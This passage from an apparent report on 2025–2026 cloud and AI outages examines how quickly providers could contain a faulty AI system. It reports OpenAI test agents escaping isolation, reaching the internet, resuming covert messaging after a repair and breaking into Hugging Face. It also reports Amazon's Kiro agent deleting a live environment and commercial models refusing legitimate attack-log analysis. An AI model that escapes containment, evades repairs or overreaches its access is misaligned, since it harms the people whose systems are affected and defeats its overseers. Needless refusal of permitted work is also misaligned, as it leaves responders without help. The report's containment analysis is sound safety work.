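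Anthropic's outages in August 2026 were more serious because the models themselves were unavailable. Android Authority's *Is Claude down for you?* (2026) reports that errors began across four models at about 3 a.m. US Eastern time on 5 August, and that Anthropic was still repairing one of them nearly seven hours later. NoCrash's *Is Claude / Anthropic down?*, a monitoring page that draws on Anthropic's notices, lists four more incidents between 18 and 20 August, lasting from 27 minutes to just over two hours.

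Another outage followed on 24 August. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) says the errors lasted 2 hours and 46 minutes, from 04:50 to 07:36 UTC. They affected the chat website, the API, the programming tool Claude Code and the office assistant Cowork. The Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* gives 3 hours and 24 minutes, counting from Anthropic's first notice to its last. The newspaper also reports that the version for governments kept working, which suggests that Anthropic runs it at least partly separately. Anthropic posted its first notice 16 minutes after the errors began, much faster than Google did in either of its large outages.

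Anthropic said within 40 minutes that it had identified the cause, but its incident record doesn't include it. The Next Web's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* points out that when several products fail together, users experience the loss of one dependency, and that the fault could lie in a shared service, request routing or a lack of capacity. Because several models failed at once, a defect in any single model is an unlikely cause. A customer deciding whether to buy Claude through AWS as a backup would want to know which fault it was, because the backup would probably have worked if the fault was in Anthropic's own API, but might not have if Anthropic was short of machines everywhere.

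According to International Business Times UK's *Another Claude Outage Hits Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic attributed some earlier incidents to demand that exceeded its computing capacity. It attributed an outage on 2 June to a bug in the part of Claude Code that divides a large programming task among several AI processes. On 29 July, users received an error message meaning that Anthropic's servers were overloaded. Such errors can set off the retry loops that Huang and colleagues studied, but Anthropic hasn't said whether retries prolonged any of its outages.

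The same article cites the tracking service StatusGator, which counted 155 Claude outages between January and the end of July, or about five a week. Many must have been minor, because Anthropic's status page typically showed more than 99% uptime over any 90 days. But 99% is low for cloud computing. It allows almost 22 hours of failure in 90 days, while the 99.9% that Google Cloud aimed for in a single zone allows about two. An AI assistant may be the least reliable component of a bank's payment app, so the bank should make sure that payments still go through when the assistant doesn't answer.

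There is little evidence about how customers coped with these outages. About half of the complaints on 29 July concerned Claude Code, and the article describes stalled programming projects and paused code reviews. Most of this work can wait a few hours. The harm would be greater if a hospital or a call centre relied on the model to deal with waiting patients or callers.

An AI service can also fail while it appears to be working. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on infrastructure faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers. It admitted that finding and fixing them had taken longer than it wanted. Uptime figures don't capture such a failure, because every request gets an answer.

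### Azure OpenAI in Sweden, September 2026

Microsoft has published a much fuller account of a failure in its Azure OpenAI Service on 29 September 2026. Customers using AI models in the Sweden Central region had errors and delays from 10:03 a.m. to 3:58 p.m. UTC. The problem was in looking up customers' accounts, not in the models.

Before a model can answer a request, the service must get the customer's account settings from a backend service that the whole region shares. The backend reads them from a cache in front of a database. Other internal services that call the backend keep their own caches, so most lookups never reach it. If those caches normally handle 95% of lookups, for example, losing them multiplies the backend's traffic by 20.

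At 9:38 a.m. Microsoft began a planned update of one of these internal services. The update cleared the service's caches during the region's peak hours, and two defects in how the service read its caches sent most lookups directly to the backend. By about 10:00 the backend was receiving roughly 20 times its normal traffic. The backend's cache reached its limit and slowed down, so each network connection stayed open longer, and clients retried requests that had timed out. The machines ran out of connections and could no longer reach either the cache or the database.

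An automatic health check then turned the overload into a long outage. Each copy of the backend had to connect to the database to pass the check, and the system restarted any copy that failed. As more copies restarted, fewer were left to handle the traffic, and the retries overloaded those too. Retries multiplied the requests while restarts reduced capacity, so both factors of the safe-load formula contributed to this metastable failure.

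Microsoft's monitoring raised an alert at 10:17. At 11:30 engineers found that connections to the cache and the database were timing out, but they did not confirm that the database was healthy until 1:55 p.m. They changed the number of copies and gave them more processing power and memory, but this did not help. At 3:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer needed the database. The restarts stopped and the service recovered 18 minutes later. The engineers traced the surge to the update at 4:30, after the outage had ended.

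Like AWS's health checks in October 2025, this health check makes sense in the usual case, when a single copy loses its connection. It caused harm here because many copies lost their connections for the same reason, and restarting them reduced capacity without restoring the connections.

Microsoft has since added alerts for the load on the cache. It planned to limit sudden surges of traffic and enlarge the cache by October 2026, and to divide the cache into parts by December. It hasn't published how many customers had errors or who they were. It is also unclear how much it helped customers to let Microsoft send their requests to other regions. Models there could have answered, but not if a request still needed an account lookup in Sweden first.

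### Outages blamed on AI tools

An AI agent is a model that takes actions on its own, such as running commands or changing files. Engineers at cloud companies now use agents, some of which have been able to change systems that customers rely on.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that errors involving AWS's own AI tools had led to at least two outages in December 2025. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, a Reuters story on the report, says that in mid-December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes one of the newspaper's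 sources, a senior AWS employee, who said that the engineers had let the AI fix a problem without intervening and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was in mainland China. Even a worse mistake there would probably have stayed within AWS's separate China partition. Amazon calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". It has not released its internal report, so outsiders can't settle that disagreement.

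The two accounts of the December event are easier to reconcile. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, but argues that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It's right that limiting permissions would have stopped a careless engineer as well as an agent. Still, an engineer fixing a small problem would probably not have deleted the whole environment, so "not AI" seems too strong. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to live systems, which addresses both explanations.

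A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out, and the Financial Times linked the trouble to AI tools, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents and that AWS wasn't involved. In one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as unrelated to AI, which is hard to accept in full because an engineer who opens an old wiki page can often see that it is old, but the same advice from an AI tool may look current.

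Microsoft ruled out AI early in the much larger Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. IBTimes Australia quotes a first statement that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista reports that the later post-incident report also excluded AI tools. The detailed explanation, an old defect that appeared under heavy load, is consistent with this. But Microsoft and Amazon both sell AI tools and have a commercial interest in clearing them. Post-incident reports also tend to describe a faulty change but not how it was written, so a list of outages attributed to AI would miss cases in which a tool wrote the code and a person approved it.

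So far, AI tools have played a part in few known outages at AWS and Amazon, and those outages were much smaller than the ones that began with ordinary software or power faults.

### From OpenAI's tests to Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for developers around the world. The tests measured how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the tests and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but agents reached it.

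The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents brought down an internal OpenAI service for installing software |
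| 5–8 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI started an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident |
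| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report |

The outage on 4 July is a clear case of agents bringing down a service, though only OpenAI's own staff and systems used it. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but the test design overlooked this service, which they all had access to and used to pass messages to each other.

Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its credentials. It found no sign that they had changed its public models or datasets, or the software it distributes. This limited the harm, because a tampered model could have reached every organisation that downloaded it. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, reported the intrusion to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

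Agents used accounts on four other services during the intrusion, according to OpenAI (2026), and got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI said the events did not affect its products or its customers' data.

The slow diagnosis is the most worrying part. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it to its own tests, including four days after Hugging Face's public notice. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' messages. They repaired the service as if it had an ordinary security problem, and the agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July.

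Afterwards OpenAI shut down the main model involved, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. It also delayed its largest training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring its agents.

While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to analyze a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. They first tried leading commercial models, but the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. Other companies that rely on the same commercial models to investigate attacks could meet the same refusals, which would not appear in uptime figures. Hugging Face advises companies to choose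 and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it.

### Withdrawing a model

A developer can also switch off a working model on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the evening of 12 June, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and the related but more restricted Mythos 5. In a statement quoted on Willison's technology blog (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

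Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers who bought Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft lost access, as did those who used Anthropic's own website. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's products on 1 July, after about 18 days, and the company was still restoring access through the three clouds when The Tech Portal reported its return. The interruption lasted far longer than Microsoft's 24-hour outage in November, and spreading work over several cloud providers gave no protection.

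Most customers probably lost little, however. The model was three days old, so few firms could have built anything important on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. New sessions switched to the user's default model or to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Claude Marketplaces, an unofficial site for Claude users. Programs that requested Fable 5 by name received errors until someone edited them, unless their developers had already named a substitute. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would do more harm. The firms could still switch, but they would have to check that the replacement handled their tasks, which takes longer than changing a name.

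The outage was worldwide because Anthropic could only turn off the model for everyone, although the order concerned only some users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make the next order less disruptive, but every user might have to prove their citizenship.

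To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic added a narrower control, a filter that detects requests linked to the reported weakness and sends them to Opus 4.8. The company says the filter stops more than 99% of these requests in tests. Anthropic also argued that other leading models could find the same software flaws, and that hardly any advanced model could stay on sale if every such weakness led to a withdrawal. That may be right, but Anthropic had an interest in making this argument because its own product had been withdrawn.

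In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after more trouble with agents. Tool use means letting a model act through other software, for example by running code or opening web pages. Press reports treated the pause mainly as a halt to training, so it probably disrupted customers much less than the Fable 5 suspension. If a developer did stop tool use in a product on sale, the product would lose only some of its functions. A bank's assistant could still explain what a fee was for but couldn't look up a customer's balance, and a coding agent could suggest a repair but not make it.

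## What the outages imply for containing a fault inside AI infrastructure

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and OpenAI paused its training runs, each company was stopping its own systems and knew which ones to stop. A fault inside infrastructure that many companies share is harder to contain. If a bad update to a widely used model, or an AI agent with stolen credentials, started doing damage in a cloud region that also serves banks and hospitals, someone would have to notice it, find the cause, stop it and then restore everything else. No provider has reported such an event on a large scale, but providers have published how long the same steps took in ordinary outages.

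### Response times in eight outages

One of these outages began inside an AI service. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety-filtering service that all its Gemini models use. According to Google Cloud (2026), certain requests then disrupted the filter and reduced its capacity. Because the models shared the filter, this caused a common-mode failure, and customers in US regions and those using Gemini's worldwide address got overload errors from every model. Monitoring raised an alert after 17 minutes, and engineers restored the previous settings.

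The times below start from when customers first had trouble, except those in the spread column, which start from the change or failure that set off the outage. El Cronista (2026) took its Microsoft 365 times from Microsoft's final report.

| Outage | Spread | Cause found | Fault stopped | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Seconds, to every region | 10 min | 40 min | Up to 2 h 40 min |
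| AWS, October 2025 | At once, across one region | 50 min | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | 4 min, to most sites worldwide | Within 1 h 29 min | 2 h 9 min | 8 h 24 min |
| Gemini, February 2026 | Not published | Alert after 17 min, cause later | Not published | 1 h 58 min |
| Azure OpenAI, Sweden, September 2026 | 22 min, within one region | 5 h 37 min for the restart loop, 6 h 27 min for the update behind it | 5 h 37 min | 5 h 55 min |
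| Azure gateways, 30 September 2026 | Region by region, to 33 regions | 3 h 25 min | 5 h 45 min | 5 h 45 min |
| Google London, October 2026 | 16 min, to the two healthy zones | Not published | 1 h 20 min, when power returned | 6 h 8 min |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Under 2 h, to over 80% of servers | 3 h to see that servers were missing | 15 h for the first servers | 23 h 50 min |

A pessimist could argue from these outages that a serious AI fault in shared infrastructure would do most of its harm before anyone stopped it. The argument depends on four claims. A fault in a shared component spreads faster than people respond. The tools they need often run on the platform that has failed. Automatic recovery can spread the fault further. Operators hesitate to stop a shared service because doing so causes an outage across many sectors.

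### Do faults spread faster than people respond?

When a provider sent out a bad setting, the setting reached nearly everything before anyone could act. Front Door's automated protection system blocked further changes two minutes after the first crash, but most sites had already loaded the faulty settings.

Overloads spread more slowly. The Microsoft 365 gateways took up to two hours to go down, so in principle people had time to step in, but they used it looking for heavy traffic when the real problem was a defect Microsoft had installed more than three months earlier. Google's engineers found their fault in ten minutes, probably because it appeared moments after a change. Microsoft's staff spent more than five hours on the Azure OpenAI fault in Sweden, and Microsoft says its existing measurements didn't clearly show that the machines had run out of connections.

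So the claim holds for most of these outages, but for two reasons. A slower rollout would have helped against the bad settings, while the engineers dealing with the overloads needed a quicker way to tell what was wrong.

The table also leaves out faults that were stopped in time, because these rarely lead to a public report. Front Door's protection system caught the bad metadata of 7 October 2025 before it did any harm, and each provider may have had hundreds of similar catches. The eight outages therefore show how badly a response can go, but they are little help in estimating how often responses go badly.

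Finding and stopping the fault usually took less time than restoring service. In five of the seven outages with times for both, service took about two hours or more to recover after the fault had stopped. For an AI problem, this means a halt would disrupt service for far longer than the minutes it takes to order one.

### Do the tools fail with the platform?

Customers often lose the tools they use to monitor and control their systems during an outage. During Google's outage of June 2025, the public status page and some customers' own monitoring were down. In the AWS outage, some customers couldn't sign in to the management website for about an hour and a half, even to manage systems outside Virginia. If a bank in Frankfurt had tried to shut down a misbehaving AI job then, it might have been unable to log in, although a program that already held valid credentials for Frankfurt could probably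 have sent the command.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) on the November outage lists the security product Defender and the device-management product Intune among the affected services, so some customers may have lost email and some of their ability to detect attacks on the same day. Google's customer-support assistant runs on Gemini, so it had trouble during the Gemini outage, when customers were most likely to need it.

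Providers' own engineers were better off. Google's staff put the off switch in place in every region within 40 minutes, while the status page was still down or had only just returned. AWS's engineers took longer. AWS says that a temporary fix at 1:15 a.m., 87 minutes into the outage, repaired internal tools and "unblocked further recovery". The engineers restored the addresses 70 minutes later. If the tools had worked from the start, the repair might have come about an hour earlier. That would have helped, but most of the fourteen-and-a-half-hour outage would still have happened.

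### Does automatic recovery spread the fault?

Automated systems meant to keep services running made four of the eight outages worse. Health checks removed good capacity at AWS and kept restarting healthy servers in Sweden. In London, automatic failover filled the healthy zones to capacity. The Microsoft 365 traffic system overloaded one group of servers after another.

Automatic recovery also fixed some of the problems. The Azure gateways reconnected customers by loading settings from their own disks, and the London databases that had healthy copies elsewhere switched to them without help. Broadly, automatic recovery worked when it restored settings that had recently worked or moved work to a place with room for it, but did harm when it acted on a wrong diagnosis.

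Automatic recovery, which customers want in an ordinary outage, can make an AI fault harder to contain. In London, Google's Dataflow service sent new data-processing jobs to healthy zones within about a minute, and the software that manages each cluster of machines began rescheduling jobs 20 minutes after electricity returned to the computer halls. Software of this kind restarts jobs that disappear, perhaps in another building. If the job were an AI agent that someone was trying to stop, cutting the power to the data centre would move the agent instead of stopping it, unless the operator also cancelled the job in the scheduler.

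### Do operators hesitate to stop a shared service?

There is less evidence for this claim, because none of the eight outages required a provider to switch off a healthy, busy service because it suspected a fault. Two episodes come close. AWS's engineers took nearly two hours to limit the work reaching its collapsed lease manager, the system that tracks its physical machines, partly because they were careful not to cause further trouble. For a week, Microsoft blocked its customers from changing their Front Door settings, which Tiwari and colleagues call a "difficult decision", although the websites kept running.

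Operators were less reluctant to shut systems down or keep them down when this caused little disruption or the service was already down. Google's engineers in London delayed restoring services for several hours so that the storage devices could recover without losing data. In June 2026 a fire at another company's data centre in Delhi forced an emergency shutdown of the network equipment there, including Google's. The decision was easy because the equipment could not be left running in a burning building. Google rerouted its traffic, and some customers had slower connections for more than two weeks.

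The Fable 5 suspension is the closest thing to a worldwide halt of a working AI service, but it gives little evidence about whether a provider would hesitate to halt its own service, because a government ordered the suspension and the model was three days old.

### What a shutdown has to be worth

Whether hesitation is a mistake depends on the sums involved. Suppose that shutting down a shared service costs C, that there is a chance p that the suspected problem is serious, and that a shutdown would prevent harm H if it is. Stopping pays, on average, when:

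p × H > C, or H > C ÷ p

If a shutdown costs $500 million and there is a 1% chance that the problem is serious, shutting down is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $50 billion in harm when the problem is serious. That is more than thirty times CyberCube's highest estimate of the insured loss from the CrowdStrike fault of 2024, although insured losses are only part of the total. An operator who stopped the service on every such suspicion would be wrong 99 times in 100, and customers would soon leave. On these numbers, waiting is usually the right choice.

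The threshold can fall a great deal if the operator changes any of the numbers:

| Action | Cost | Chance of a serious problem | Harm avoided must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole service | $500 million | 1% | $50 billion |
| Cut off one region with 10% of the business | $50 million | 1% | $5 billion |
| Cut off one customer group with 1% of the business | $5 million | 1% | $500 million |
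| Stop the whole service after a test has raised the chance | $500 million | 17% | $3 billion |
| Stop the whole service, but restart it in 10 minutes | $58 million | 1% | $5.8 billion |

The rows for one region and one customer group apply only if the operator knows where the problem is. If the region with 10% of the business is no more likely than any other to contain the fault, cutting it off has only a 10% chance of working. The threshold is then $50 million ÷ (1% × 10%), which is $50 billion again. A narrow cut is better than a broad one only to the extent that somebody has located the problem. The operator also has to make the cut before the problem moves, and Google's bad policy of June 2025 would have left only a few seconds to do so.

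The 17% comes from a hypothetical test that catches 80% of serious problems and gives a false alarm in 4% of harmless cases. If the chance of a serious problem was 1% before the test, it is about 17% after an alarm. Testing takes time, and engineers in the outages needed between ten minutes and more than five hours to find a cause. Still, a short check is often worthwhile. If a serious problem did $2 billion of damage an hour, waiting an hour at a 1% chance would cost $20 million on average, compared with $500 million for an immediate shutdown. The case for waiting is weaker if the damage can't be reversed or grows faster with each hour.

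The row for a quick restart splits the $500 million cost of a false alarm into ten hours at $50 million each, one to check for a fault with the service off and nine to bring it back. The long recovery times in the outages make that split realistic. Front Door's machines took about four and a half hours to reload their settings in October 2025, and Microsoft has since set a target of under 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would cut the cost of a false alarm to about $58 million. A provider that can restart that quickly can justify stopping on much weaker evidence, although companies usually justify faster recovery by the hours it saves in ordinary outages.

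The operator doesn't bear all of these costs, however. Suppose it bears 20% of the cost of a shutdown, through refunds and lost customers, but only 1% of the harm from a serious AI problem, because most of that harm falls on other people. Stopping is then worthwhile for the operator only if the total harm exceeds $1 trillion. These percentages are invented, and a developer might fear lawsuits or a ban enough to count much more of the harm. But an operator whose share of the harm is smaller than its share of the shutdown cost will wait longer than society would want. A regulator with no stake in the service, by contrast, may order a halt too readily.

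### The case for concentration

Concentration also has advantages for containment. If most advanced AI runs in the data centres of a few companies, an order to halt it has to reach only those companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that computing providers should serve as intermediaries in AI regulation by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. A provider can usually tell whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing it uses, without reading the customer's data.

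The outages support the practical part of this argument. Once Google's off switch was ready, the company put it in place in every region in about 15 minutes. Microsoft tested the reversal of the gateway change in one region, then reversed it in all the others within the hour. AWS disabled its faulty address software worldwide. By contrast, no single company could stop the WannaCry malware of 2017 on every infected device, and the owners had to repair their own machines.

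But a provider can enforce a rule only when it knows a customer is breaking it. The size and type of a job would show that a customer was running a large model, and how heavily, but not whether the model's answers were right. The provider could help carry out a halt that someone else had decided on, but would have more trouble deciding on one itself.

Halting a model at one provider may not be enough, even when there are few providers. Four companies sell access to Claude models, so a halt at one would leave the models running at the other three. It would be better to act through Claude's developer. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

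A fast worldwide control is also dangerous. Google's bad policy reached every region through the channel that its usage limits rely on, and an attacker or a faulty program with access to a worldwide off switch could do similar damage. Microsoft has slowed its channel for customer settings for this reason, but the same slowdown would also delay a halt sent through that channel.

Concentration makes a shutdown faster to carry out but more disruptive, because the shutdown also stops unrelated customers. Whether concentration helps overall depends on how finely the provider can divide its systems, which varies. Microsoft has thousands of capacity units for its office gateways, but the divisions between them failed in November 2026.

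### Where the comparison with outages breaks down

Providers detected the outages quickly. Google's engineers were at work within two minutes of the crashes in June 2025, and the first alerts in four other outages came after 4 to 17 minutes. Intermittent faults were harder to detect. AWS's load balancers began to have connection errors at 5:30 a.m. on the day of its outage, but the company's monitoring didn't detect the problem until 6:52, possibly because machines were failing their health checks and then passing them again.

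A misbehaving AI system might corrupt results while every service keeps running. A lending model could approve slightly too many bad loans, or a coding assistant could add a subtle flaw to the programs it writes. Ordinary faults have come close to this. ThousandEyes inferred that some copies of Google's permission system treated the blank policy as a rule denying everyone. Users noticed because their requests failed. If the software had treated the blanks as permission for everyone, the requests would have succeeded and few people would have complained. AWS's support website had a similar weakness, since its designers had prepared for missing answers but not for wrong ones.

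In 2025, infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers, and Anthropic took longer than it wanted to find them. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. Both delays were far longer than any in the table, even though the companies were running tests or receiving complaints at the time.

Slow detection also makes the usual remedy, rolling back to an earlier state, less effective. Restoring old settings ends an outage, but it doesn't undo the loans that a model approved in the meantime. If a model has been corrupting a database for nine days, last week's backup already contains bad records. Something similar happened with Front Door within minutes, when its software saved the faulty settings as the last known good configuration. To repair corrupted data, somebody would have to work out which records the AI changed, so a complete log of its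 actions would matter as much as a backup.

An ordinary fault also doesn't change its behaviour in response to a repair. A bad setting, for example, does the same thing on every machine. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July 2026, within days of the rebuild of the service they had used to do so. Whether or not the agents were trying to get round the repair, closing one route is not enough when a system can find others. Response times from outages are therefore optimistic estimates of how long an adaptive problem would take to contain, because one correct repair was enough in those outages.

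In another respect, the outages make containment look harder than it is. An AI problem may sit in one model, which its developer can withdraw without disrupting the database a hospital uses. Stopping a training run is easier still, because no customers are waiting for its output. The $500 million figure fits an outage of a shared cloud service. Halting a single model that has a good substitute could cost a small fraction of that, and would then be worthwhile on much weaker evidence.

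### Work that outlasts an order to stop

Static stability protects customers well in an outage, but it may make containment harder. Work that can keep running without the systems that manage it may also keep running when someone tries to stop it through those systems.

AWS's outage shows how an order to stop an AI agent could be delayed. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but a physical machine whose lease had expired needed a new one before the servers on it could change state, such as by shutting down or rebooting. Leases began to expire soon after 11:48 p.m., and the last ones were not restored until 5:28 a.m. If a company had ordered an AI agent's server to stop at midnight, the order might have waited for hours while the agent kept running, although AWS doesn't say how many shutdown requests the outage delayed. During Google's outage in London, a few copies of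 its Memorystore database kept answering customers normally for up to a day, but customers couldn't resize them or export their data.

The recovery method that worked well on Azure's gateways has the same drawback. If an operator tried to cut off a customer by withholding settings, the gateway would presumably load its stored copy and reconnect half an hour later.

A permission that expires can stop a workload even when operators have lost access to the control plane, because the workload stops by itself unless the control plane keeps renewing the permission. With a three-hour permission, a workload would have kept running through the 2 hours and 37 minutes that DynamoDB's address was missing during the AWS outage, but someone who had lost access to the control plane might also wait three hours for a dangerous job to stop. A ten-minute permission would stop the job sooner, but it would also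 have stopped every other workload with the same rule during the outage.

It makes sense to set the length of permissions by the kind of work, since no single length suits every system. A payment system should keep running through a control-plane failure. An AI agent that can change other people's systems, or an experiment with reduced safeguards, should probably stop when nobody can supervise it. Stopping does little harm to experiments, which can start again the next day. It is more disruptive for agents that customers rely on, so developers would be tempted to give them long permissions.

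### Measures that the outages support

Google's June 2025 outage is the clearest argument for staged rollout, because a first stage limited to internal projects would have exposed the blank fields. The Front Door outage shows that each stage must last longer than a fault takes to appear. If an AI model gives subtly worse answers, the fault might take days to show, so each stage would need tests of the answers as well as a check that the servers are up.

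The rules must also apply when staff are in a hurry. The Front Door incident of 9 October 2025 happened because staff bypassed the protection system during a clean-up, and Microsoft now sends clean-ups through the same stages as other changes. Emergency stops need a faster route, which is safest if it can only switch things off. Google's off switch, for example, disabled one piece of software and could not send out a new policy.

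**Isolation between parts needs testing.** Microsoft 365 had thousands of partitions that failed on the day they were needed, and Google had a database with two of its three copies in one building. Both systems would have looked well separated on a diagram. A useful drill for AI services is to cut off one model, region or group of customers on a working day and see whether everything else keeps running. Anthropic couldn't cut off only the users named in the government's order, so it cut off everybody. Isolation also has to suit the equipment. Tiwari and colleagues say that traditional methods, such as giving each customer separate hardware, are impractical at Front Door's sites, where hundreds of thousands of customers share the same machines. Microsoft has to use software to divide its customers into groups instead, which leaves more room for a software mistake to reconnect them.

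A status page, an emergency sign-in system and the commands that stop a workload should run on something that the suspected platform can't take down. GitLab lost its handbook, its monitoring and its usual route to Google's support staff at the same time, and AWS's engineers had to repair their own tools before they could finish the main repair. The same advice applies to AI tools for investigating an attack, as Hugging Face's staff found when commercial models refused the work.

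**Agreed authority to shut down.** AWS's engineers had no procedure for the lease manager's collapse. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the agents' messages that colleagues had seen weeks earlier, so authority alone wouldn't have helped them much. The shutdown sum suggests dividing the decision by cost. An engineer on duty could have standing permission to cut off a customer group at a cost of $5 million, while a full stop at $500 million would need an executive who can be reached at night and has agreed beforehand what evidence is enough. UK regulators can already direct the four designated providers, but only where financial stability is at risk, and they would be slower than the provider's own staff.

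Staff also need to practice using their authority. After the London outage, Google rewrote its emergency procedure for a lost power supply and had the site's staff rehearse it twice per shift. The procedure includes starting the generators by hand in the roughly five minutes before the batteries run out, which is too little time to look up who is allowed to do what. Rehearsing this often would be excessive for a full AI shutdown but reasonable for the smaller cuts that on-duty engineers would make.

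**Fallbacks for customers.** Teams largely kept working in November 2026 because it could switch to a second gateway system, while Exchange Online couldn't. After the Fable 5 suspension, new sessions moved to another model. Fallbacks help customers directly and also make a full stop easier for the operator to justify. If they halve the cost of a full stop, from $500 million to $250 million, the harm that justifies one falls from $50 billion to $25 billion. The fallback must not share the suspected fault, so a bank worried about a defect in one model should switch to a different model, not to the same model on another cloud. For the assistant in its payment app, a page of written answers and a phone number may be enough, as long as payments don't depend on the assistant.
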